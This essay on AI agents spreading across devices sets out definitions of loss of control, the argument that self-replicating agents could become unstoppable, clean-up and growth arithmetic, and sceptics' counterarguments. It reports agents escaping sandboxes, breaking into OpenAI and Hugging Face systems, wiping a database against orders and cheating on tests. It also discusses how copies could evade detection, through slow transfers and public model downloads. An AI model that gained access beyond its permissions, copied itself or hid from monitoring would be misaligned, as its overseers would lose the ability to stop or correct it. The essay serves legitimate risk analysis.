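# AI agents that spread across many devices: the loss-of-control argument and the case for limiting their access

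## How an AI agent comes to act on many devices, and what losing control of it means

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can act on computers as well as answer questions. Firms use agents to write software, answer mail, place orders and manage rented servers, and in much of this work one agent uses several machines. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, though definitions differ on whether it must also be irreversible. Some researchers and AI developers argue that an agent with access to many machines, or the ability to gain it, could become hard to oversee and perhaps impossible to stop. Others answer that such an agent will be contained by ordinary computer security, scarce computing power and its lack of any aim to escape control. A third group holds that, whoever is right, the practical question is what people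 let agents access.

People on all sides of the debate describe agents as "spreading" or "moving between devices". These phrases cover several different events, and in some of them nothing moves. Who can still switch the agent off depends largely on which event has happened, so it helps to know what an agent consists of and where each part is located.

### The parts of an agent

The model itself is a file of weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, and holding it in memory requires at least thirteen data-centre chips of 80 gigabytes each. Storing the numbers less precisely shrinks the file but reduces quality somewhat. Because the files are so large, most users never hold the weights of the models they use. Instead, the developer keeps the weights in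 a data centre and sells access over the internet, where customers send and receive text. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download.

A model cannot open a mailbox by itself. It needs a harness, a program that gives it instructions, memory and tools. The harness sends the model standing instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far, all as text. If the model's reply contains a request in an agreed format, for instance to search a mailbox or run a command, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer with no request or the harness reaches a limit on time or money.

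The harness can run on a laptop or a cheap rented server, provided it can reach the model over the network. The instructions and memory are usually text files stored beside it. In OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular early in 2026, the files that distinguish one agent from another come to about 50 kilobytes, one twenty-millionth of the terabyte above. The harness also needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that other systems accept as proof that it is allowed to enter or act.

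The machines the agent acts on need none of these parts. A mail server, or a phone whose owner has linked it to the agent, carries out commands from any program that presents a valid credential. When people say an agent is "on" their phone, they often mean that the phone accepts commands from a program running elsewhere.

The agent relies on three kinds of machine, often with different owners, and each owner can interrupt it. The company that runs the model can stop responding to the harness's requests. Whoever controls the computer running the harness can end the program. Whoever runs the mail server, or holds the account on it, can cancel the agent's credential.

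### What "moving between devices" can mean

A firm of twenty people might set up an AI agent to assist its office manager. The agent gets access to the manager's mailbox and calendar, an account with a cloud provider (a company that rents out servers), and the manager's work phone, on which it can read and send messages. The harness runs on a computer in the office. The model runs in the developer's data centre, and the firm uses a secret key to access it and pays for each use.

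This assistant already acts on four systems because people gave it access to them. It sends them commands without moving onto them itself. The mailbox, the calendar, the cloud account and the phone are its affordances, meaning the resources and channels through which it can affect the world. Its permissions are its authorisations to take particular actions through them, such as drafting mail without sending it. Affordances and permissions together make up its action scope, which is everything it can do. Access deserves close attention because an agent that can use cloud infrastructure has opportunities to create new computing resources, or to copy model weights out, that a customer-service chatbot lacks. This is the reason given in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international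 organisations.

In this case, the firm has all the controls it needs to stop the agent. It can end the program on the office computer, cancel the key to the model, and withdraw the four credentials one by one. The developer can also cut off the firm's account, but has no reason to unless someone complains or its own monitoring raises an alarm. Ending the program does not undo what the assistant has already set up. A mail-forwarding rule it created last month will keep forwarding mail, and a server it rented will keep running.

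Now suppose the manager asks the assistant for a missing invoice, which is in a supplier's online portal that the assistant has no password for. The assistant requests a password reset in the manager's name. The reset link arrives in the mailbox and the confirmation code arrives on the phone, and the assistant can read both. Access to the mailbox or the phone doesn't look dangerous alone, but with both, the assistant can get into almost any account the manager has. The agent has gained access that nobody meant to give it. Its model and harness are still where they were, but more systems now accept its commands.

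The firm can still end the program, and the developer can still refuse to answer the agent's requests to the model, so either of them can stop the whole agent within a minute once someone notices. But the firm no longer has a complete list of the credentials to cancel. The supplier controls access to its portal, and its records show an ordinary customer login. An agent that reaches the developer's own machines is harder to stop, because the controls for shutting off the model are there too. That possibility became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, reports that agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests that summer compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

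The remaining way for an agent to act on many devices is self-replication, which means setting up a working copy of itself on another machine. Its two forms differ in how hard they are to carry out and in who can stop them.

One form of spreading involves copying the model's weights. The office assistant's own weights never leave the developer's data centre, so it would have to break in there to steal them. It could get a similar result with an open-weight model. Through the firm's cloud account, it rents a server with enough chips, downloads the model, installs a harness and adds its own instructions and memory. The new agent has the old one's files but runs on a different, possibly weaker, model. Whether it is "the same agent" depends partly on how the term is defined, and Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the relevant capability as creating or maintaining "copies or variants".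 The original developer cannot shut down such a copy. The cloud provider can shut down the server, and so can the firm for as long as it controls the account and knows that the server exists. If the copy runs on a machine that the agent broke into, shutting it down is up to that machine's owner, who may not know it is there. Nobody can withdraw the open-weight model itself once others have downloaded it.

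The other form copies only the harness and the instructions, not the weights. The assistant rents the smallest server available, installs the harness from its public download page, copies over its 50 kilobytes of text and supplies a key to the developer's model. Two agents are now running, and both send requests to the same company's model at every step. Administrators follow much the same procedure whenever they install such software. Over a slow office connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, the text takes a fraction of a second to send, while a terabyte of weights would take more than nine days.

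A copy without weights is easier to make, but it depends on someone else to run the model, and somebody has to pay for each call. As long as the copy uses the firm's key, cancelling that key stops both the original and the copy. If the copy obtains its own key, the developer must work out which of its many customer accounts belongs to the copy. A copy can also switch to a competing company's model, often by changing a setting, and then the first developer can no longer stop it by cutting off access, though the hosting company can still close the server. The nearest familiar comparison is a computer virus, which also needs a host, but an agent can rewrite its own instructions and try another approach when the first one fails. Later copies may therefore differ from the first, and the ones people find will be those that last longest.

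Either form of copying would be routine administration if the manager had asked for a backup assistant on a second server. The same steps create a rogue deployment when they leave a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

### Two official definitions

Whether any of these events counts as a loss of control depends on the definition, and the two most influential definitions in policy set different thresholds.

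In their 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to "operate outside of anyone's control", when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. They discuss only active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control, and leave out the passive kind, in which people gradually lose control by relying heavily on AI, without any system resisting. Active loss of control requires three conditions: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity (a tendency when given the choice) to use them in harmful ways, and people have deployed it where it has or can gain the access to do damage. The House of Lords Library, which briefs the upper house of the British parliament, reports that experts disagree on when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk.

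The European Union's definition of loss of control has a lower threshold and covers more cases, since the loss need not be permanent or expensive to reverse. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary and that developers can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and was also one of the working-group chairs for the EU chapter, so the difference in definitions is not a disagreement between rival camps.

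*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares the EU definition with the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. Humans arguably fail to "reliably direct" a model whenever it cheats on a test. They also failed to direct a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The EU wording, read literally, therefore covers events that have already happened. The *International AI Safety Report* definition excludes them because regaining control was easy. The 2025 edition of that report used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues observed that this left unclear whether a case would count if recovery was possible but very costly. The 2026 wording includes such cases.

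A second difference, which matters more for agents that spread, is that the EU definition concerns a *model*, while the *International AI Safety Report* concerns AI *systems*. If the office assistant has copied its harness to a rented server unnoticed, its developer can still direct, modify and shut down the model at will. On a literal reading, nobody has lost control of the model, although an agent that nobody authorised is using it. On the same reading, the developer of an open-weight model has lost control of it, because the developer cannot shut down the copies that others have downloaded, however well they behave. The drafters cannot have intended either result. A definition for agents has to cover the model, harness and credentials together, because the last remaining way to stop the agent may be through any of them.

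The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has since moved in that direction. Its press release of 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), treats control as lost once people can no longer reliably steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts autonomously. This is close to the EU wording, but it refers to a "system" instead of a "model" and doesn't require the loss to be hard to reverse.

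Whether loss of control has already happened depends on the definition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, the Hindustan Times reported. The newspaper also cited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, which counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August 2026. Russell has a good case under the UN panel's definition, but probably not under the *International AI Safety Report*'s, because people did stop the agents in the events he had in mind. Much of the public argument over whether the danger is real or speculative comes from people using the same phrase for both definitions.

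### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues propose replacing the single threshold with degrees along two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, and it has two components: stopping the AI system from doing more damage, and halting the harmful process it has already started. An assistant that has rented a server and then gone quiet scores low on the first component but may still score on the second.

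The three degrees are these:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that cause great damage and are difficult to contain, but possible, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

To find out what people mean by the term, Stix and colleagues went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of economic damage. They took that estimate as a stand-in for severity and for persistence alike, and put it on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, on which one dollar scores 0 and 550 trillion dollars scores 100:

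score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The threshold between Deviation and Bounded is 1.4 billion dollars, or 62 points. In a 2011 assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost a billion dollars or more. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation to set the threshold. All 12 scenarios exceed it, and the least costly, at about 30 billion dollars, scores 71. Eight are Bounded, and the four that end in human extinction are Strict.

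They conclude that the EU code should not count Deviation as loss of control, partly because no concrete scenario in the literature is mild enough to be Deviation. That is weak evidence, because authors who write about catastrophe choose catastrophic examples. Their other reason is that the code classes loss of control as a "systemic" risk, and such risks must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. This is a better argument about what the drafters intended, but it does not settle how anyone else should use the phrase, and the UN panel's later definition sets no such minimum.

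The office assistant can land in several places on this scale. The costs in the table are invented.

| What the assistant does | Cost and score | EU code, read literally | *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Apollo's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a chair when told only to compare prices | $400 (18) | Arguably met | Not met | Deviation |
| Resets passwords and leaks a supplier's records; the firm stops it that day | $50,000 (32) | Arguably met | Not met | Deviation |
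| Copies its harness to a rented server, where it runs unnoticed for months | $3,000 (24) | Unclear, as the developer still controls the model | Not met if closing the server is enough | Deviation by cost, though hard to find |
| Does the same in 100,000 offices, with copies at many hosting companies | $2 billion (63) | Met if people cannot reliably direct or stop the model | Met if regaining control is extremely costly | Bounded |

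An AI assistant in one office is unlikely to cause $1.4 billion in damage, but the same fault in 100,000 offices would reach that threshold if it caused $14,000 in each. An agent can therefore reach the threshold without becoming more capable or copying itself, simply because many customers have installed it. If every installation calls one developer's model, however, that developer can stop them all at once, which keeps persistence low even where the damage is high. The office example could lead to strict loss of control only if the agent had much greater capabilities and access to systems far more critical than a calendar.

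The row for the unnoticed copy is hard to place. The copy costs little and may last a long time, so its severity is low and its persistence high. On a graph with two independent axes, it would sit alone in one corner. But Stix and colleagues use the same dollar figure for both axes, which puts every event on the diagonal, and their three degrees run up that diagonal. They acknowledge that the two measures need not coincide in every case, but consider them close enough for the 12 scenarios on their graph. The measures are not close enough for an agent that has spread but done no harm yet. Stix and colleagues add that loss of control can happen so gradually that nobody can say when it occurred, and that some small deviations may be early signs of something larger. A copy on a forgotten server could be one of these signs, but the three-thousand-dollar figure would not reflect that.

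## The case that a spreading agent could become impossible to stop

A copy on one forgotten server may be hard to find, but once found it is easy to stop. The claim that people could one day be unable to stop an agent at all needs much more than a hidden copy. Advocates tend to give it in a sentence or two. Set out in full, the strongest version has five premises:

1. People give AI agents wide access to other systems, or the agents are able to gain it.
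2. An agent can use the access it has to get more, up to and including setting up working copies of itself on machines that its operators do not control.
3. At least one agent will do this against its operators' wishes.
4. Stopping the agent then means reaching every copy, because any copy left running can start the spread again.
5. Responders find and remove copies more slowly than the copies make new ones.

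If all five are true, an agent will spread sooner or later and no ordinary clean-up will end it. Responders could still disconnect so many machines that the agent had nothing left to run on, so "impossible" here has to mean impossible without more disruption than people would accept. An accident in 2024 gives some idea of that disruption. Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* reports that a faulty update from a single cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, small businesses and government offices around the world.

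### What each premise adds

Wide access is the least disputed of the five, since firms already grant it, as the office manager's firm did with four accounts. The argument also doesn't require it, because an agent good enough at breaking into computers could start from a single internet connection.

The ability to extend access turns a local fault into a spreading one. RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides the ability into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out, setting up on other computers, and staying there for long periods. An agent that copies only its harness doesn't need to copy the weights, but it still needs to do the other three. Older malicious software could already spread by itself, but the people behind Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under remote command) that disrupted much of the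 internet in 2016, had to rework the program by hand for each new type of chip. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied Mirai, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the prospect of AI doing that work is new. He does not think that recent experiments by the AI developer Anthropic demonstrated it convincingly.

Most of the theoretical dispute is about whether an agent would spread against its operators' wishes, and in particular whether it would resist being stopped. But the argument that an agent could become impossible to stop does not depend on the agent wanting to survive. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes in the Hürriyet article an agent that bends the rules to finish its task and rents computing power from an outside provider. The original developer can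 no longer switch it off. Either the agent pays its own bills, or the people who pay do not know that it is there.

An advocate can also drop the premise and assume instead that a person launches a spreading agent on purpose. This version is stronger because it works even if every model does exactly as its user says. It needs only one willing person among all those who can download an open-weight model. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) cites Jacob Klein, head of threat intelligence at Anthropic, on malicious users who have already switched to open-source models when safeguards on Anthropic's model, Claude, got in their way. A launcher might keep a command channel to the agent, which the police could seize. A launcher who omits or loses that channel is no better placed to stop the agent than anyone else.

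The argument that a spread would not end starts from the premise that responders must reach every copy. Someone can stop an agent that depends on one company's model at a single point, but copies that carry their own weights have no such point. In a research post of 12 October 2026, Anthropic said that software of the second type would be "challenging to shut down" for this reason, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, agreed in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that an AI system spreading without a central service might be difficult to contain. Both descriptions are weaker than "impossible", so the conclusion also depends on the last premise, about speed.

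### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known version of the claim a month before that post, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He starts from the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The damage was small, he writes, but a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what its developers intended) could have done catastrophic harm. He worries that such a swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within 6 to 12 months, and he puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

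Amodei forecasts what a swarm could do but does not say how likely it is to do it. He also says little about what taking over the internet would involve, as Sabin notes. The word "persistent" implies that the botnet would be hard to remove, but he does not call it unstoppable. On Stix and colleagues' loss-of-control scale, damage of $100 billion to $900 billion scores 75 to 81, which is classed as Bounded, meaning it could still be contained.

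The forecast covers about March to September 2027, so events have not yet tested it. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration all had outages, which some people took as early signs that it was coming true. The Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's belief that a superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* instead reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem at Microsoft, a software bug at the bank and a router installation at the aviation agency.

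Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written that November, that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can inspect it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He hopes to prevent one of the five premises, that agents act against their operators' wishes, from coming true, and he wants developers to slow down so that they have time to do this. That remedy does less against a person who deliberately launches a spreading agent with a model that is already public.

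Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, goes further. He told The Guardian that the world is rapidly approaching the point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue ...", because it could copy its own weights to thousands of computers around the world. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the remark alongside Palisade's experiments, in which models copied themselves when researchers told them to. Ladish cites the number of copies and their locations, but not how fast responders could remove them. Thousands of copies would not by themselves make an AI impossible to shut down, as the arithmetic below shows.

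In November 2026, Stuart Russell said that OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to agents that had broken into Hugging Face and then come back, according to the Hindustan Times. He added that similar events could easily occur in financial markets. The July events support the premises that agents can gain and extend access without permission, but they offer little support for the idea that nobody could stop such agents, since people did stop these ones. Russell's larger question, how humans can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves, would arise even if an agent stayed in one data centre.

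The *International AI Safety Report* is not enough reason to add Yoshua Bengio to this list. The report states that it does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, its chair, and that it recommends no specific policies. In his signed foreword, Bengio writes of "daunting challenges" and says that working with the experts left him hopeful. The report's three conditions for active loss of control (capability, propensity and access) correspond closely to the first three premises. Anyone making the argument can use these conditions, but they do not commit Bengio to its conclusion.

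Anthropic's October post comes closest to the whole argument, but its conclusion is milder than Ladish's. It predicts that some agents will run on hardware outside human control, and it advises people to make systems harder to infect and to prepare for a world in which such replicators are "here to stay", as quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Botnets have been around since the early days of the internet, and nobody has got rid of them either. A spreading agent could be just as permanent and still be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. The harm depends on what the copies can do, which none of the five premises covers.

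### How thorough a clean-up has to be

Suppose an agent has 1,000 copies running, and responders remove each one with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. The chance that they remove all of them is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, so the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

A clean-up that almost never fails on any single machine is therefore more likely than not to miss at least one. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers.

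| Copies running | Each removed with probability 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

For every tenfold increase in copies, responders must cut the share they miss by a factor of ten to keep the same odds. Real botnets are bigger than anything in the table. Kimwolf, which Cybernews reported on in 2025, infected more than 1.8 million Android devices, and a clean-up that fixed 99.9% of them would have left about 1,800 infected. This is the strongest argument for the premise that responders must reach every copy.

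### When the number of copies grows

A surviving copy matters only if it can rebuild the population. Let R be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone removes it, similar to the measure epidemiologists use for the spread of an infection. The population grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. After twenty generations, 1,000 copies become about 6,700 if R is 1.1 and about 120 if R is 0.9.

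Even with R above 1, a single surviving copy may not restart the spread, because someone may remove it before it copies itself. In the simplest model, where copying and removal happen at random at constant rates, the line descending from one copy dies out with probability 1/R. If R is 2, that probability is 50%, and the 63% chance that some copy survives the clean-up becomes a 39% chance that some copy survives and rebuilds a lasting population. If R is 1.1, the chance that a copy survives and rebuilds is 9%.

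The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about speed, and less on the premise about reaching every copy. As long as responders hold R below 1, the population keeps shrinking, so they do not need to find the last copy. If they cannot keep R that low, one thorough clean-up only gains them time.

How much time they gain depends on how quickly the copies double. For a replicator living on cheap household devices, Anthropic's researchers mention a "doubling time of days", in a passage quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026). If responders repeat the same clean-up at regular intervals, the population shrinks as long as the interval is shorter than

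doubling time × log₂(1 / share of copies missed).

If an agent's copies double every three days, responders can contain it with a clean-up that misses one copy in a thousand, provided they repeat it at least every thirty days. If the clean-up misses one copy in ten, they have to repeat it at least every ten days. Repeated clean-ups can therefore make up for fairly sloppy work when the agent spreads slowly. If the copies double every hour, responders have to repeat the first clean-up every ten hours and the second about every three hours and twenty minutes, which would be beyond most organisations unless they automated the work.

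Responders also can't start until they notice the spread. According to the Hindustan Times, the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19. Those agents were not multiplying in this way, so the case shows only how long detection can take, even at a company that knows its own agents well. In eight days, a population that doubles every three days grows about sixfold. One that doubles every hour would grow from one copy to a million in twenty hours, if it found a million machines to run on.

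A copy that carries its own weights has to send several gigabytes to each new device, so the faster the agent spreads, the more traffic defenders can see. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic's researchers describe this as a trade-off between stealth and speed that favours defenders. An advocate of the argument therefore cannot simply assume an agent that is both very fast and very quiet. An agent that copies only its 50-kilobyte harness comes closer to being both, but it relies on a company to run its model.

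### What the independence assumption hides

The 63% figure assumes that copies survive or fail independently of each other, but copies of the same agent have a lot in common. Suppose all 1,000 share one weakness, and a measure that exploits it has a 99.9% chance of working on all of them and otherwise works on none. Each copy's odds are the same as before, but the chance that any survive falls from 63% to 0.1%, and if any survive, all 1,000 do. The average number of survivors is one under either assumption, but responders would much prefer the second because they would almost always stop every copy.

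A common supplier has a similar effect. If every copy uses the same company's model, and that company has a 90% chance of cutting them all off at once, the chance of a survivor drops from 63% to about 6%, even if responders do no better otherwise. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, made this point to Sabin about AI swarms in general. Agents that use commercial models can be monitored and cut off, and attackers who use open-source models still have to pay for computing power. Either way, he said, defenders have "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

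Cutting off a model supplier stops only the copies that depend on it. If 900 of the 1,000 copies use a commercial model and 100 run on their own weights, the cutoff stops the 900. The other 100 match the first row of the table, which gives a 9.5% chance that at least one survives a 99.9% clean-up. An agent able to change its model or rewrite its harness could produce this kind of variety as it spread, and each change might remove a weakness that the copies had shared.

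Successive clean-ups are not independent either. The first removes the copies that are easiest to find, such as those on well-run networks, so the remaining copies are disproportionately on devices that nobody looks after. A method that caught 99.9% of copies the first time will probably catch a smaller share the second time, so the intervals worked out above are too favourable to the responders.

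Shared suppliers can help a spreading agent too. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. The company behind the 2024 outage could reach machines worldwide with one update. A supplier with that reach could clean many infected machines in an afternoon, but an agent that took over its update system could infect them just as quickly.

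## The case that ordinary security and scarce computing power will contain such agents

Most sceptics accept that firms give AI agents wide access and that an agent can misuse it. They deny that an agent could keep extending its access across defended networks, or that its copies could multiply faster than responders remove them. Many also doubt that agents would try to spread unless told to, but their main objections don't depend on this and would apply equally to an agent that somebody had deliberately launched to spread.

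Palisade Research's experiments of May 2026 prompted several of these objections. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that broke into servers and set up working copies of open-weight models there. The security specialists who commented did not dispute the result, but they doubted that it would carry over to real networks.

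### Defended networks

Jamieson O'Reilly, who specialises in offensive cybersecurity, told The Guardian that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". He expected the results to look far less scary on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring, Futurism reports. He added that malware has copied itself between machines for decades, but as far as he knew nobody had yet made a language model do this in the wild.

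Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each target was a website with one flaw that was easy to exploit, and it had none of the usual protections, such as limits on repeated attempts or software that detects intruders. Each site held the username and password for the server it ran on, which real sites rarely expose. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack. They say that hacking ability is advancing anyway and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. This is a fair defence of the study, but O'Reilly's objection still holds, because a spreading agent has to break in before it can copy anything.

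Air and colleagues' better reply is that the agent can copy itself faster than companies detect intruders. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a figure they cite from the security firm Mandiant. Ten days is long enough for at least 240 rounds of copying. But this comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because Mandiant's figure covers intrusions in general, and few intruders move a huge file every hour. The agent would also need a new victim for every copy, and Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

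Detection can be much faster than ten days. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September case is better evidence because OpenAI already knew what the July attack looked like when it ran the replay.

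OpenAI's monitoring examines the model's internal activity and reasoning as well as its use of tools. Most defenders lack this access. A hospital whose server an agent has broken into, for example, can see only network traffic and its own logs. Monitoring also requires substantial extra computing, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts at about 20%.

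Sceptics can also point to earlier predictions that failed. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who used to work on AI at Meta, discusses why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" that people have predicted since the early 2000s never arrived, and why AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, partly by finding and fixing bugs in bulk. But Saxe does not dismiss the danger. He told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal", but that the models had changed and are now capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

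### The size of the file

O'Reilly also objected that a model is too big to move quietly. He said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network after every break-in would be like walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present because it needs so many resources.

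The time it takes to send a model depends on its size and the speed of the line:

seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 / line speed in bits per second.

Copying a model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each over a one-gigabit-per-second line would take 432 seconds, or about seven minutes. The table compares this with larger and more compressed models. The fourth column shows the transfer time if the agent uses only 1% of the line to avoid attention. The last column shows how many 80-gigabyte chips are needed to hold the weights alone; a running model also needs some memory for the text it is processing.

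| Parameters, and bytes for each | File size | Time at full speed | Time at 1% of the line | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion, 2 bytes | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 12 hours | 1 |
| 27 billion, ½ byte | 13.5 GB | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 1 |
| 122 billion, 1 byte | 122 GB | 16 minutes | 27 hours | 2 |
| 1.05 trillion, 2 bytes | 2.1 TB | 4.7 hours | 19 days | 27 |
| 1.05 trillion, ½ byte | 525 GB | 70 minutes | 5 days | 7 |

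The objection is strong against the largest models. An agent that needs 2.1 terabytes for each copy must either use the whole network connection for most of a working day or spread the transfer over almost three weeks, and then it needs a victim with 27 suitable chips. The objection is much weaker against a model of 27 billion parameters, which takes up 54 gigabytes. Many companies move that much data every night when they back up their files.

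Smaller and compressed models therefore weaken the sceptics' argument. Halving the bytes per parameter halves both the transfer time and the memory needed, with some loss of quality. The third row is close to the roughly 119 gigabytes that Palisade's agents moved. In the same experiments, a newer model with 27 billion parameters succeeded more often than an older one with 122 billion, so an agent may need to transfer less data each year to do the same work.

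But sceptics can make a narrower claim. The most capable models are still large, and an agent that switches to a small one to spread more easily loses some of the skill it needs to get past real defences. If defenders also use the best models to find their own weaknesses, a small model that could have broken into their networks a year ago may no longer be able to.

An agent can also avoid sending the file across the victim's network. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent noticed that the model was publicly available and, without anyone suggesting it, had the new machine download it from Hugging Face. The download still uses the victim's internet connection, but it looks like an engineer setting up a model. Air and colleagues add that their agents used several different transfer methods, so a defender who watches for only one will miss the others.

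An agent that copies only its harness avoids moving the large model weights, but it depends on a model supplier that can cut it off. This trade-off is probably the sceptics' best argument. An agent could try to escape it by running the weights on one hijacked server that hundreds of copies of the harness would use. Very little data would then move between machines, and no lawful company would be supplying the model. But shutting down that server would stop every copy that relied on it, unless the agent had a spare.

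### Who pays for the hardware

Every running copy uses chips that somebody owns. Air and colleagues put the hourly rent at $1 to $2 for one A100, an older data-centre chip that can run the 27-billion-parameter model, and $5 to $8 for a pair of newer H100s. Running 1,000 copies of the smaller model, each on its own A100, would therefore cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. Running 1,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model, each on 27 H100s, would cost roughly $1.6 million to $2.6 million a day. Copies could share chips to reduce these costs, but they would then get less work done.

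An agent would have to keep earning or stealing money to pay for computing power, and cloud companies would have payment records and account details to investigate. It would also compete for chips with companies that have contracts, credit and a legitimate use for them. Sceptics think that even if police cannot stop an agent from committing fraud, they can make it hard to turn the proceeds into computing power.

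One objection is that an agent can avoid paying for computing power by breaking into other people's machines. The July takeover of part of OpenAI's infrastructure, which Russell described at the Hindustan Times summit, shows that agents can take scarce hardware. However, they took it from the company already running them, which is easier than finding it elsewhere.

Owners are more likely to notice stolen time on an AI chip than on a household gadget. A fridge can host malicious software for years because nobody checks what it is computing. A chip that rents for at least $24 a day usually has an owner who wants to use it and will notice when it is busy or slow. Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small share of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips. They expect that share to grow as models shrink and more organisations install the hardware, and they note that their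 smaller models are already within the size range of high-end consumer graphics cards. If those cards become good enough hosts, home gaming computers will become targets, and few of those have anyone monitoring them.

Renting is also harder to police than the sceptics suggest. Used graphics cards are sold privately, and an agent with money could pay people to rent servers or set up a company in their own names. Strict identity checks in one country would push such customers to providers in another. These measures can probably keep a rogue agent short of computing power, but keeping it from getting any would require far tighter controls on an ordinary commercial product.

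### Outnumbered by lawful systems

Sceptics argue that even if an agent got past all of these obstacles, its copies would still be outnumbered. Lawful companies own most of the world's AI chips, so they could run many more agents to defend systems than the escaped agent could run to attack them. Making more copies would not help the agent much either, because a larger population has to break into more systems and spend more money, which leaves more evidence.

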